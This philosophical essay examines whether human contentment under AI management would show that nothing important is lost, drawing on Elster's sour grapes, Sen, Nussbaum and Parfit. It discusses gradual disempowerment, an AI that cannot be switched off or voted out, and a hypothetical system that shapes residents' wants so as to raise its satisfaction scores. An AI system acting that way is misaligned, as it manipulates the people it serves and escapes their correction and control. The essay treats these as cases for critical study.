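# Adaptive preferences and human contentment under AI management

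## What is the argument from contentment?

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form or change because of what they can or cannot get. Someone who has no chance of getting a thing may stop wanting it and sincerely report being satisfied without it. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox that calls grapes sour when it cannot reach them. Philosophers and economists have argued about such preferences since the 1980s, mostly in relation to poverty and the subordination of women. Governments, charities and employers often ask people whether they are satisfied, and the answers may mean less if people have changed what they want to fit their circumstances.

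The same difficulty arises under AI management, where AI systems make or steer the decisions that govern people's options. According to the argument from contentment, nothing important would be wrong in such a future if people were safe, comfortable and satisfied. If the argument is sound, much of the worry about humans losing control to machines is misplaced, as long as the machines treat people well. Anyone who rejects it has to explain what these people are missing, even though they don't notice anything missing.

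### Where the claim comes from

The best-known picture of comfortable life under machines began as a warning. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine about an early robot, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on what might happen if a computer in charge of a country's economy or nuclear defences put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky thought humans might never get control back and would survive only because the machines let them: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Pulling the plug would not help, since a country can no more do without the system that runs its economy than without food. Minsky later complained that the article had misquoted him, so the exact wording deserves some caution. Darrach also reported a worry among Minsky's colleagues at MIT that, even without a catastrophe,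 a machine cleverer than people would be a severe shock to "man's sense of his own worth". The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since replied to the remark about pets that a benevolent machine would still be a master.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge took a far more relaxed view in an essay of November 2025. Millidge was criticising an argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who claimed in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence without any sudden machine takeover. They argued that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people, such as workers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, economies and states stop needing people and may lose that reason to serve them.

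Millidge grants that losing power to AI would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but asks what the median human would lose. If that person didn't do their job, someone almost identical would, and they can lose that job in a recession for reasons they never learn. Their shopping doesn't move prices, and their vote doesn't decide elections. Algorithms they don't understand pick much of what they watch, and nobody asked them whether they wanted smartphones. Millidge says the median person is still reasonably happy and finds meaning in family, friends and hobbies. If near-total powerlessness is already normal, Millidge asks, why should this person care whether the bureaucrats and bankers are human or artificial? Similarly, the descendants of aristocrats have lost their families' power, but most wouldn't give up modern medicine and live with smallpox to get it back. Millidge suggests that AI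 government might even serve the median person better than human government does.

The essay does not promise comfort. Millidge thinks a single dominant superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would leave them nothing, and that fierce competition among many AIs could slowly squeeze out whatever they had. The claim is about worlds where people keep some share of the output, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment: humans stay rich in absolute terms and lose their say. (In absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs, and nobody would call them content.)

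Millidge's claim about the happiness of the median person needs checking, since the essay gives no figures for it, and so does the move from one person's power to everybody's. A single shopper has no effect on the price of coffee, but Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and labour's share of GDP at around 60%, and those two flows are a large part of why shops stock coffee. Similarly, a single vote has almost no effect, but governments behave differently when they can lose elections. So a person's individual power could stay close to zero while they lose the collective protection that made powerlessness bearable.

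Millidge could reply that losing this protection matters only if it makes life worse, and that otherwise the median person has lost nothing they would miss. Kulveit and colleagues disagree. They write that even if quality of life never fell below today's level, the result would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. The dispute is over whether a loss can count when nobody feels it, which forecasts of living standards cannot settle.

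The main reason to expect AIs to be generous is that generosity would take few of their resources. A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that an advanced AI would have no use for human labour, so, unlike farmers with factory-farmed animals, it would have no motive to mistreat people in order to exploit them. A slight regard for human welfare, like what people might feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, would then be enough to give people a good life on a tiny share of the available resources. One commenter objected that leaving the Earth its sunlight might be as small a sacrifice for a superintelligence as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, yet billionaires do not give everyone a couple of dollars.

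The appendix to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) also treats the resources needed to keep humans happy as negligible. Its list of possible futures includes a "benevolent dictator", which governs people for their own benefit, and a "zookeeper", which keeps some of them alive and cares for them up to a point. The appendix rates the zookeeper future "very bad". The argument from contentment assumes that the AI would be a benevolent dictator rather than a zookeeper.

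### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. People under AI management would be content.
2. Contentment is good evidence of wellbeing, that is, of how well a person's life goes for that person.
3. If people fare well and do not object, their dignity (their standing as persons to whom others owe respect) is intact.
4. So nothing important would be wrong.

The forecast that people would be content is a factual claim. Its truth depends on whether people living under constraint report contentment, whether AI systems already change what satisfies people, and how satisfied people are when algorithms direct their work.

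Even if the forecast of contentment holds, the argument also requires contentment to be a sign of wellbeing. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrusted that sign in deprived people. Anyone assessing the argument therefore has to ask when satisfaction is evidence of wellbeing and which adaptations are sensible. A fifty-year-old who stops hoping to become a concert pianist, for example, has not obviously lost anything by it. AI management adds a complication, because the system being judged may also have influenced how people feel about it.

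The step about dignity is a moral claim that no survey could establish. Even if everyone surveyed tells the truth, it remains open whether their contentment shows that the system respects the people it manages and, since the step relies on people not objecting, whether contentment can count as consent to AI rule.

The last step, that nothing important is wrong, also doesn't follow from the earlier ones unless we assume that only wellbeing and dignity matter. Kulveit and colleagues would reject that assumption, and so would anyone who thinks it matters in itself that people govern themselves.

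### Advice, direction, government

AI management can mean several very different arrangements. In one, an AI system only advises a person, suggesting a film, a doctor or a better wording for a letter, and the person is free to ignore it. The advice doesn't change the person's feasible set, meaning the options actually open to them, though it may affect which of those options they notice.

An AI system that directs a worker has more control. For example, it assigns a driver's deliveries, sets the pace and scores the results, and a driver who ignores it may lose shifts. But the driver still goes home at the end of the day, and can look for another employer, join a union or go to court.

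An AI system that governs a society also has power over those exits. It decides on housing, clinics and the courts' budget, so it sets the terms on which anyone could escape its decisions or contest them.

One arrangement can turn into another without anyone choosing the change. Darrach reported that AI experts in 1970 expected economic planners, faced with growing complexity, to gradually hand computers nearly complete control of national economies. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same drift inside firms, where a company that insists on strict human oversight of its AI systems loses ground to one that does not.

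People already take advice from AI systems and work under them, so researchers can ask how they feel about it. But researchers mostly have to infer what life would be like under AI government, using those cases and the experiences of people who have lived under tight constraints imposed by humans.

In an invented town, one AI system runs housing, work, health care and the budget, down to who gets which flat and which clinic gets the new scanner. The heating works, appointments run on time, and there is no hidden plan to harm anyone. In a survey, 92% of residents say they are satisfied. But nobody can replace the system. No vote could remove it, and switching it off would also stop the heating and the clinics. This is a small-scale version of Minsky's point about the plug.

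The description omits what the residents wanted before the system arrived, whether the system helped shape what they want now, and what the other 8% would say if asked. Any of these facts could change the verdict on the town, even if the 92% figure stayed the same.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Whether the satisfied residents are doing well depends partly on what wellbeing is. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes the usual distinction between wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else, and wellbeing, which is what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, a classification that has become standard.

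Hedonism, the view that wellbeing consists in pleasant experience, is the theory most favorable to the argument from contentment. If the residents feel good, they fare well, however the feeling came about. But a survey answer may not reflect how someone has felt, since a person can tick "satisfied" after a string of dull, anxious days. Happiness research usually relies on self-reports, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* suggests that many people in the field assume a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it.

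The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life while they believed it was all real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. The town's flats and friendships are real. But if residents enjoy a monthly forum on the budget and believe that it affects spending, while the system ignores it, then in that one respect they are like people on the machine. Hedonists can answer that their own theory explains the intuition against plugging in, because people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, so it is no surprise that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run through this one thought experiment.

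**Desire theory** holds that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. The word "satisfaction" can mislead here, because a desire can come true or fail without the person feeling anything. Parfit imagines an exile who badly wanted to be a good parent. The children's lives go wrong because of the exile's own mistakes, but the exile never finds out. On versions of the theory that count all desires about one's own life, the exile's life has gone worse, however contented the exile is.

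In another of Parfit's cases, someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and the supply will never run out. The dose gives no pleasure, but going without it soon hurts. If wellbeing were the sum of fulfilled desires, this would be a great benefit, because a strong desire would be fulfilled every day for life. Parfit finds that implausible and concludes that the desires that count are global ones, about one's life or some part of it taken as a whole. Considering their lives as a whole, most people would prefer not to become addicts. An AI system that gave the town's residents new, easily met wants and then promptly met them would be doing much the same thing as the person offering the drug.

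But global desires can also adapt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk in earliest childhood. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he has no idea what such a life would be like, and chooses to stay. Children who grew up in the town would likewise have no idea what self-government would be like. One response is to count the desires people would have if they were fully informed. This is only a limited fix, because on a strict reading people benefit only from the fulfillment of desires they actually have. Residents who would want a say if they knew more, but do not want one now, would gain nothing from getting it.

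Parfit makes a further point that applies to anyone who is glad of the life they have. Suppose he can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and that he would never regret either choice. Being glad afterwards cannot show that he chose the better evening, since he would have been glad either way. He can ask instead how glad he would have been in each case. Similarly, the residents may be content with the system but might have been even more content running the town themselves, and the survey cannot show whether they would have been.

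**Objective list theory** holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being "manipulated" and being "deprived of liberty or dignity". On this view contentment is at most one good among several, and the town could have too little of the others. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist because they disregard people's own views about what is good for them. A common compromise is to treat an item on the list as good for someone only if they also enjoy it or want it.

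A list like Parfit's also disrupts the order of the argument, which first establishes that people fare well and then infers that their dignity is intact. If losing dignity is itself one way a life can go badly, we can't judge how well people fare overall until we know whether their dignity is intact.

### Contentment, endorsement and consent

The 92% figure is about contentment, which here means being satisfied with one's life or situation, as people feel it and as they report it. Contentment covers more than one state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness distinguishes accounts of happiness as pleasure, as satisfaction with one's life, and as an overall emotional condition. A resident who is cheerful most days might give the survey the same answer as one who is gloomy but thinks life has turned out fairly well.

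Endorsement is approval of one's situation after reflection. A woman who moves home to nurse her father may be tired and lonely and still, on thinking it over, approve of what she is doing. Someone else may enjoy every evening on the phone but, when asked, say they would rather not spend their evenings that way. To learn whether the town's residents endorse the system, one would have to tell them how it makes its decisions and what the alternatives are, give them time, and then ask again. Some of the 92% might change their answer, and so might some of the 8%.

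Consent differs in kind from contentment because it is something a person does. A patient who signs the form for an operation she dreads has consented without being content. Her comfort under anaesthetic would not give the surgeon permission to do anything she had not agreed to. The town's survey recorded how people feel, but it did not include a request to authorise the system, and residents had nowhere to send a refusal.

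## How do people come to want only what they can have?

Whether the town's residents have adapted to the system depends on what adapting means, and most discussions of that start with Jon Elster. His essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) appeared in a collection on utilitarianism, and a slightly different version became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice if people's wants adjust to what is possible for them. He put the question to utilitarians, who judge arrangements by the welfare they produce and often measure welfare by whether people get what they want. He used the fable of the fox and the sour grapes as his example. By the utilitarian measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm, because it doesn't want them. But it stopped wanting them only because it believed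 it would never get them, so its lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them out of reach. Elster's question also applies to the town's 92%. If residents gave up wanting a say in the budget once they saw that they would never have one, their satisfaction can't show that it was right to leave them out.

The title chapter of Elster's *Sour Grapes* opens with the French poet La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with a question that Elster's critics have kept asking: whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

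### Five things adaptation is not

Elster thought people adapt their preferences without intending to. Wanting many things you can't have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension by changing what you want. He distinguished this from five other processes that can leave a person with similar wants.

One way is by learning. A farm labourer who dreads the city may move there and find, after a year, that he prefers it. To tell whether he has learned something or just got used to his surroundings, Elster would look at what happens when he goes back. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something about it. If his old preference returns once he is living on the farm again, his wants had just adapted to where he lived. This is only a rule of thumb, since an addict's new preference may be just as hard to reverse.

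People also narrow their own options on purpose, which Elster calls precommitment. A couple may marry partly so that neither can walk out on a whim. Like people with adaptive preferences, they want what they have, but they wanted it before they restricted their options. This difference can fade, because after twenty years the marriage itself may be what keeps them from wanting anyone else. Elster notes that other couples refuse to marry because they want to be sure that their love isn't an adaptation.

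A missed promotion shows how adaptation differs from rationalisation and character planning. Someone who tells themselves that their superiors fear their ability has changed their beliefs about the situation, which Elster calls rationalisation. If they decide instead that the top job was never worth having, they have changed what they want, which is adaptation. They might also recognise their frustration, understand its source, and build a life around the free time that the humbler job leaves them. This is character planning, the deliberate training of one's desires to fit one's situation, which Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended.

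By this standard the fox is a slightly odd example, as the philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to Elster's book. The fox mistakenly believes that ripe grapes are sour. In a purer case of adaptation, it would know how sweet they were and no longer want them.

Elster expected adaptation and character planning to have different effects. Adapted people tend to devalue what they can't have, while planners try to value what they can have more highly. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Adapted people also tend to end up wanting less than they could get.

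Finally, manipulation is covertly shaping another person's wants for one's own purposes. For example, an employer might quietly teach its staff that ambition is vulgar, because unambitious staff are cheaper to employ. In adaptation, by contrast, the change starts within the person.

### Contented subjects and their rulers

A ruler benefits from having contented subjects, but that doesn't show that the ruler made them content. The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom Elster quotes, wrote that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster thought this conflated two claims, and he rejected both as explanations of how preferences adapt.

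One possible explanation is that rulers set out to instil resignation. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's work on authority in classical antiquity, Elster found this implausible, because rulers can inspire loyalty or awe by the way they behave only if they are not deliberately trying to. Another is that nobody planned it, and the subjects are resigned because their resignation benefits the rulers. Elster replied that this benefit doesn't explain how the subjects came to feel as they do. Their frustration would be dangerous for the rulers, but the subjects stop wanting more because it would be intolerable to them.

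Elster's point about explanation is stronger than his point about what rulers can't do. In his London Review of Books review, the political philosopher Brian Barry thought Elster was too quick to call such things psychologically impossible, since people deliberately manage their own feelings all the time. Elster himself condemned the manipulation of wants "out of hand", which suggests he thought it could sometimes work.

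His objection to explaining resignation by its benefits also has a limit. Such an explanation can work if some mechanism makes the benefit sustain the resignation. A system that measured residents' reactions and kept doing whatever raised its satisfaction scores would be such a mechanism, even if nobody intended it. The residents would then be content partly because their contentment raised the scores.

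Even when people adapt their preferences without anyone prompting them, someone else may have taken away the options they stopped wanting. Elster points out that oppressed people may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but this does not mean they created the oppression.

### Testing a want

You can't tell whether a want is adaptive from the want alone, so Elster looked for evidence in the person's circumstances and other wants. His main test is whether the person was free to do otherwise. If a resident prefers the system's clinic but knows they could use an independent one across the street, necessity didn't produce the preference, though advertising or habit might have.

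When people have no alternative, their other wants provide weaker evidence of whether they like something only because it is all they can have. Someone who wants plenty of things they can't get has evidently not adjusted all their wants to what is available. So approval of the clinic from a resident who is furious about the budget is better evidence that the clinic is good than approval from a resident who likes everything. If people have only a few options and everyone's favourite is among them, we should suspect that their preferences have adapted.

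These tests came out of an argument about freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had objected that if freedom meant being able to do what you want, he could free people by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster answered that people's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things they want to do, are free to do and are also free not to do. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, warns that measures of freedom based on people's overall preferences still risk counting adaptation as a gain in freedom.

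Elster also proposed, "quite tentatively", a test that compares a person's rankings before and after their options change. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference should reverse. For example, a resident might prefer spending her evenings on the town council to working on her allotment, and prefer the allotment to watching films. If the system then abolishes the council, she may become indifferent between the council and the allotment, but under the test she should not come to prefer the allotment.

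| Her ranking afterwards | Which preferences flipped? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Council, allotment, films | None | Passes, and she still wants what she can't have |
| Council and allotment tied, then films | None | Passes, as character planning might |
| Allotment, council, films | Allotment over council | Fails |
| Films, council, allotment | Films over both others | Fails |

Losing the council gives her a reason to make more of the allotment, perhaps until the loss stops hurting, but no reason to start preferring films to the allotment, since both were available all along. Elster's example has the same pattern as the last row. A free civilian would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first and being a prisoner last.

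The resident who now puts the allotment first is harder to judge, because she may have discovered that she loves gardening. Reopening the council would be the way to find out. If she stands for her old seat, her preference had adapted to the options she had. If she keeps gardening, knowing that she could go back, she has probably learned that she prefers it.

The ranking test requires a record of what people wanted before, and children born after the council closed have no earlier ranking to compare. The freedom to do otherwise would still be a useful test for them, but the town doesn't offer it.

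### Comparing lives across changed wants

Elster then asked whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people of Britain. Historians compare wages, illness, deaths and employment between 1750 and 1850, but he thought that anyone interested in welfare should also ask what people had come to want. Better prospects can make people less satisfied. *The American Soldier*, a study of US servicemen, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster suggested that soldiers who saw promotion become common and fairly decided might have started to let themselves want it. He called this a release from adaptive preferences.

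His model of the Industrial Revolution has three states: life before industry, industrial life as it turned out, and an industrial society that spread the benefits further. The figures below are invented, but they fit his assumptions about the total satisfaction in each state.

| | Before industry | Industrial life | Benefits spread further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the old wants | 70 | 50 | 55 |
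| Judged by the new wants | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Before industrialization, people have what they like best. Afterwards, they would hate to go back, but they can also imagine something much better, and they are less satisfied than their grandparents were (60 compared with 70).

A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings can't say whether pre-industrial or industrial life is better, because each generation prefers its own. A utilitarian who adds up amounts of satisfaction has to prefer pre-industrial life. Elster found that unacceptable, because it would mean the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He argued that nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that people who adapt their preferences are tranquillising themselves. He quoted Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

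Elster believed that some frustration is good for people, because happiness requires something to look forward to, but he argued that even more frustration than is good for happiness may be worth having if autonomy requires it. He did not think people should chase ever more goods, because past some point the chase becomes an addiction. He conceded that a utilitarian could dismiss the new frustration as irrational if it came from unrealistic expectations, and that in practice expectations and wants influence each other so much that they are hard to separate.

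Barry's review objected to the comparison because hardly anybody was alive in both 1750 and 1850 to make it. Someone in 1850 might find the life of an imaginary Joe Higgins in 1750 tough, yet think it would have been all right if they had grown up as Joe. Barry thought it more sensible to ask whether Joe was happier. He also pointed out that if welfare means having many satisfied wants, rather than few unsatisfied ones, people who want more and get more could be better off. That would undermine Elster's example as history, but Elster needs only a possible case in which satisfaction falls while autonomy grows.

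Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, found that Elster's tests of autonomy can conflict. The industrial generation wants a better society than the one it has, which Elster takes as a sign of autonomy. But it also prefers industrial life to the old life, while the earlier generation preferred the old life, so it fails his test against reversed preferences. The tests therefore can't all be requirements of autonomy, and are at best separate pieces of evidence that may point in different directions. Mongin also doubted that pre-industrial people could rank a society they had no way of imagining.

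The town may be Elster's case in reverse. If its residents used to govern themselves, wanted a great deal and scored 60 for satisfaction, and now want less and score 70, anyone who rejects the tranquillisers has a reason not to treat the rise as an improvement.

### Covert influence

Elster had still not explained what is wrong with adapting. Barry observed that most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose their taste for what they can't, and saw no reason why they shouldn't. Elster answered that adaptation undermines autonomy, but in his book he treated autonomy as whatever is left once adaptation and similar processes have been ruled out. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, objected that this is circular, because an idea of autonomy that already assumes adaptation is bad can't explain why it is bad.

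Colburn also thought Elster had no clear way of separating adaptation from character planning. Elster called adaptation causal, but planning has causes too. He called it unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. He also said that planners act on desires about their own desires, but people can acquire those in bad ways too. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Getting her wish would not obviously make her more autonomous.

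According to Colburn, autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. A covert influence stops them from deciding for themselves. An influence is covert if it can explain why a person wants something only as long as the person doesn't know that this is the explanation. Suppose a cinema flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. (A market researcher famously claimed a result like this, but later admitted that he had faked the evidence.) People in the audience think that they want ice cream because it is nice. If they knew that the adverts were the only reason, they could no longer sincerely say that they wanted it because it is nice.

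The fox likewise can't go on rejecting the grapes as sour once it knows that it thinks them sour only because they are out of reach. Colburn therefore holds that adaptation is always covert, unlike character planning, in which people know what they are doing and why. Character planning can even make them more autonomous.

### Someone who knows why

The account is easiest to test on a person who knows exactly why they stopped wanting something. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn, 2015) describes a woman who responds to sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company, and now sincerely prefers a less powerful job. She would be such a person if she worked out why her preference changed.

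Colburn's discussion of the ice cream suggests three possible outcomes. She may stop preferring the lesser job and want the top job again. She may keep the preference but find independent reasons for it, such as evenings with her children, which then explain it. Or she may be unable to get rid of her lack of ambition and come to resent it, as a smoker resents a craving. In each case, she no longer sincerely holds a preference that the old explanation accounts for.

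But she might instead say, "Yes, I stopped wanting it because I could see that I would never get it. I'm glad I did." She might even have known why from the start, and watched her ambition fade without encouraging or resisting it. Colburn can say that this isn't adaptation, since he defines adaptation as unconscious, but her preference still changed because of what she could not have.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Bruckner thinks that Colburn overlooks the difference between what first caused a preference and what sustains it, and may confuse causes with justifications. If a woman has a preference because of sexism and later finds new reasons for it, those reasons may explain why she keeps it, but sexism still explains how she got it. Bruckner also passes on a referee's point that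 people can adapt their preferences to their options without any covert influence. If so, Colburn has at most explained what is wrong with some adaptive preferences.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, uses a definition of adaptive preferences that allows people to be aware that their preferences are adapting. In one example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society values doing things on his own. He sees that he can't end the persecution alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. He knows why his preferences changed, and Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices less than autonomous.

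So telling people how they came to be content is a useful check. If the town's residents learned why they had stopped wanting a say and were still content, covert influence would no longer be a good explanation of their contentment. But knowing why would not reopen the options they had lost. Colburn accepts that even a conscious adjustment can be troubling when the limits that prompted it are unjust, though he considers that a separate problem from authenticity.

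Colburn also mentions a referee's example of someone who fails to change their own desires and asks an expert in covert persuasion to do it. The person openly decides to use a hidden method, and Colburn takes that decision to be what matters. A resident who asked the system to help her stop minding about the council would be making the same kind of choice, provided the system hadn't prompted her request.

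The philosopher David Enoch looks instead at the conditions under which people adapt. As Pettigrew reports, Enoch holds that if injustice shaped a preference in the relevant way, choices based on it are not fully autonomous, even if the person endorses the preference. Pettigrew's activist seems to be a counterexample, since his preference came directly from oppression. Pettigrew also worries that the test is circular. If a system is designed to produce exactly the preferences it will then satisfy, whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are of the bad kind, which on Enoch's view depends on whether the system is oppressive. To break the circle, we would need some fact about the system that doesn't depend on what its residents have come to want, such as whether they can leave or vote it out.

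## Why did Sen and Nussbaum distrust the satisfaction of deprived people?

Sen and Nussbaum both thought the satisfaction of poor or mistreated people is a bad measure of how well they live. They looked instead at what people are able to do and to be, and were less interested than Elster in how a want arises.

In *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures at Cambridge, Sen (1985) treated this as a problem for economists, who need a way to tell whether one person lives better than another. Most of them relied on utility, a word that covers both satisfaction and the fulfilment of wants, and Sen thought they confused the two.

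Utility can be treated as the valuable thing itself or as a way of valuing other things, such as goods. The economist A. C. Pigou used both ideas. He wrote that the elements of welfare are "states of consciousness", and he also said that someone's income has grown if they want what they have gained more than what they have lost.

The two ideas can lead to opposite judgments of the same life. Suppose the system moves a resident of the town from a large flat to a small one, and she becomes easier to please over the same years. The invented numbers below show how satisfied she would be with each flat.

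| | Large flat | Small flat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 6 | 4 |
| After the move | 9 | 7 |

She moved from the large flat to the small one, and her satisfaction rose from 6 to 7. Her life has improved if satisfaction is what matters, but she ranks the large flat first in both years, so by her own ranking she is worse off. (Sen's example is the reverse, with a person who gets goods they rank higher but enjoys everything less.) Elster's ranking test would miss her loss because none of her preferences has reversed, and a satisfaction survey would record a gain.

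### Pleasure, desire and choice

Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or whatever a person chooses. For each meaning, Sen asked whether utility could be the valuable thing itself or at least a sound way of valuing other things.

Sen understood pleasure broadly, to include happiness and satisfaction. He readily agreed that happiness is valuable, but denied that it is the only valuable thing. His example is a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with their lot. He could not believe that this person was doing well "just because he is happy and satisfied".

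The argument depends almost entirely on this case, and a hedonist can resist it. Illness and overwork usually feel bad, so someone who suffers both and feels fine is rare, and our intuitions about them may be unreliable. But the hedonist then has to say that curing the illness would benefit this person only if it made them feel better or gave them more time to enjoy life. Some hedonists will accept this conclusion, though most people probably won't.

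Pleasure is no better as a way of valuing things, because being pleased is not a judgement. Sen saw nothing puzzling in a person who has learnt to be happy without something she still values. A resident might be happy without a town council and still value having one, and a survey of only her satisfaction would not show this.

Sen also doubted that desire was a good measure of well-being. People often want things because they value them, but wanting something does little to explain why they value it. How strongly people want things depends partly on what they can hope for. People whom society has treated badly may lack the courage to want what luckier people want with confidence, so a person may lack a desire only because they lack hope. "The battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute, the tamed housewife" may want very little and get all of it. Sen refused to count this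 as the same kind of success as fulfilling the demanding desires of someone better placed.

Sen was mainly concerned with comparisons between people. The economist Lionel Robbins had doubted that anyone could compare the strength of different people's desires scientifically. Sen thought that even an accurate comparison would mislead, because poor people's desires understate what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection". So if 92% of the town's residents are satisfied, against 70% in a quarrelsome city that governs itself, the gap may partly reflect how much each population dares to want.

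People make choices for many reasons besides their own benefit, such as national pride or the good of a great aunt. Choices also give no direct way to compare different people's well-being, since each person makes only their own. Some economists have tried to get round this by asking people whom they would rather be, but Sen found the answers hard to interpret.

Sen still thought happiness and desire were relevant. Happiness may have "direct and unconditional relevance" to how well someone lives, and desires can be evidence of what people value, though that evidence has systematic biases. He called utility and the standard of living "second cousins rather than siblings". On this view the contentment of the 92% is a real good and should be counted, but it doesn't measure their health, their freedom or the rest of their lives.

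### What people can do and be

One alternative to measuring satisfaction is to count what people own. Pigou himself defined a national minimum in terms of housing, medical care, education, food and leisure. Sen thought this was the right direction but didn't go far enough, because the same goods do different things for different people.

Sen imagined two poor people, A and B. A has the higher income and eats more, but also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is more undernourished than B. Sen thought it obvious that A does not have the higher standard of living, because what matters is how nourished each of them is, and food is only a means to that.

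Sen used the word "functioning" for anything a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that one has reason to value. Functionings can also be social, such as being able to appear in public without shame, an example Sen borrowed from Adam Smith. This takes more expensive clothes in a richer society.

Two people may have the same functioning but different capabilities. A religious person who fasts and a destitute person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could eat. Sen thought this difference belongs in any description of their lives. He also imagined someone who picks one way of living out of four and then loses the other three. They still have the life they chose, but he thought it "not absurd" to say that their standard of living has fallen a little. Elster had used the freedom to do otherwise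 as a test of whether a want is adaptive. For Sen, that freedom is also part of what makes a life go well. On this view, a resident who would pick the system's clinic anyway still loses something when the independent one closes.

Sen did not think every life could be given a single score. If one life is better than another in some valued respect and worse in none, it is better overall, and nobody needs to decide how much each respect matters. Other comparisons may have to stay incomplete. He compared China and India in the early 1980s, when life expectancy was 67 in China and 55 in India. More than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, against about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine between 1959 and 1961, and its citizens had less access to news. Sen thought it more informative to report these separately than to combine them into one number. A similar report on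 the town might show excellent health and housing but almost no political freedom, without having to say which mattered more.

### Women who did not complain

Nussbaum worried about what happens when governments take people's present wants as their guide. She illustrates the problem in *Women and Human Development* (2000) with the lives of working women in India.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She eventually left, got a loan through SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

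Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest or see this as wrong.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Asked afterwards what had changed most, they said, "We are cleaner now." They were also demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

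Nussbaum distinguishes between such women realising that their situation is bad and realising that they have a right to something better. Vasanti always knew that her situation was bad, so a survey might have picked up some of her unhappiness. It would probably have missed Jayamma's situation altogether, because she had realised neither.

The village women became more discontented as their lives began to improve, much as Elster's soldiers did when promotion became more common. An official who judged the programme by complaints would have called it a failure. But the women were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

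The evidence for their earlier contentment is weaker than the evidence for what followed. Nussbaum met them after the programme had begun, so she relied on their memories and on what others told her. They may have wanted clean water all along but lacked information about whom to ask, in which case their preferences had not adapted to going without it.

### Would better information be enough?

That possibility suggests the same fix as for desire theory, which is to count what people would want if they were better informed. Philosophers sometimes call this laundering preferences.

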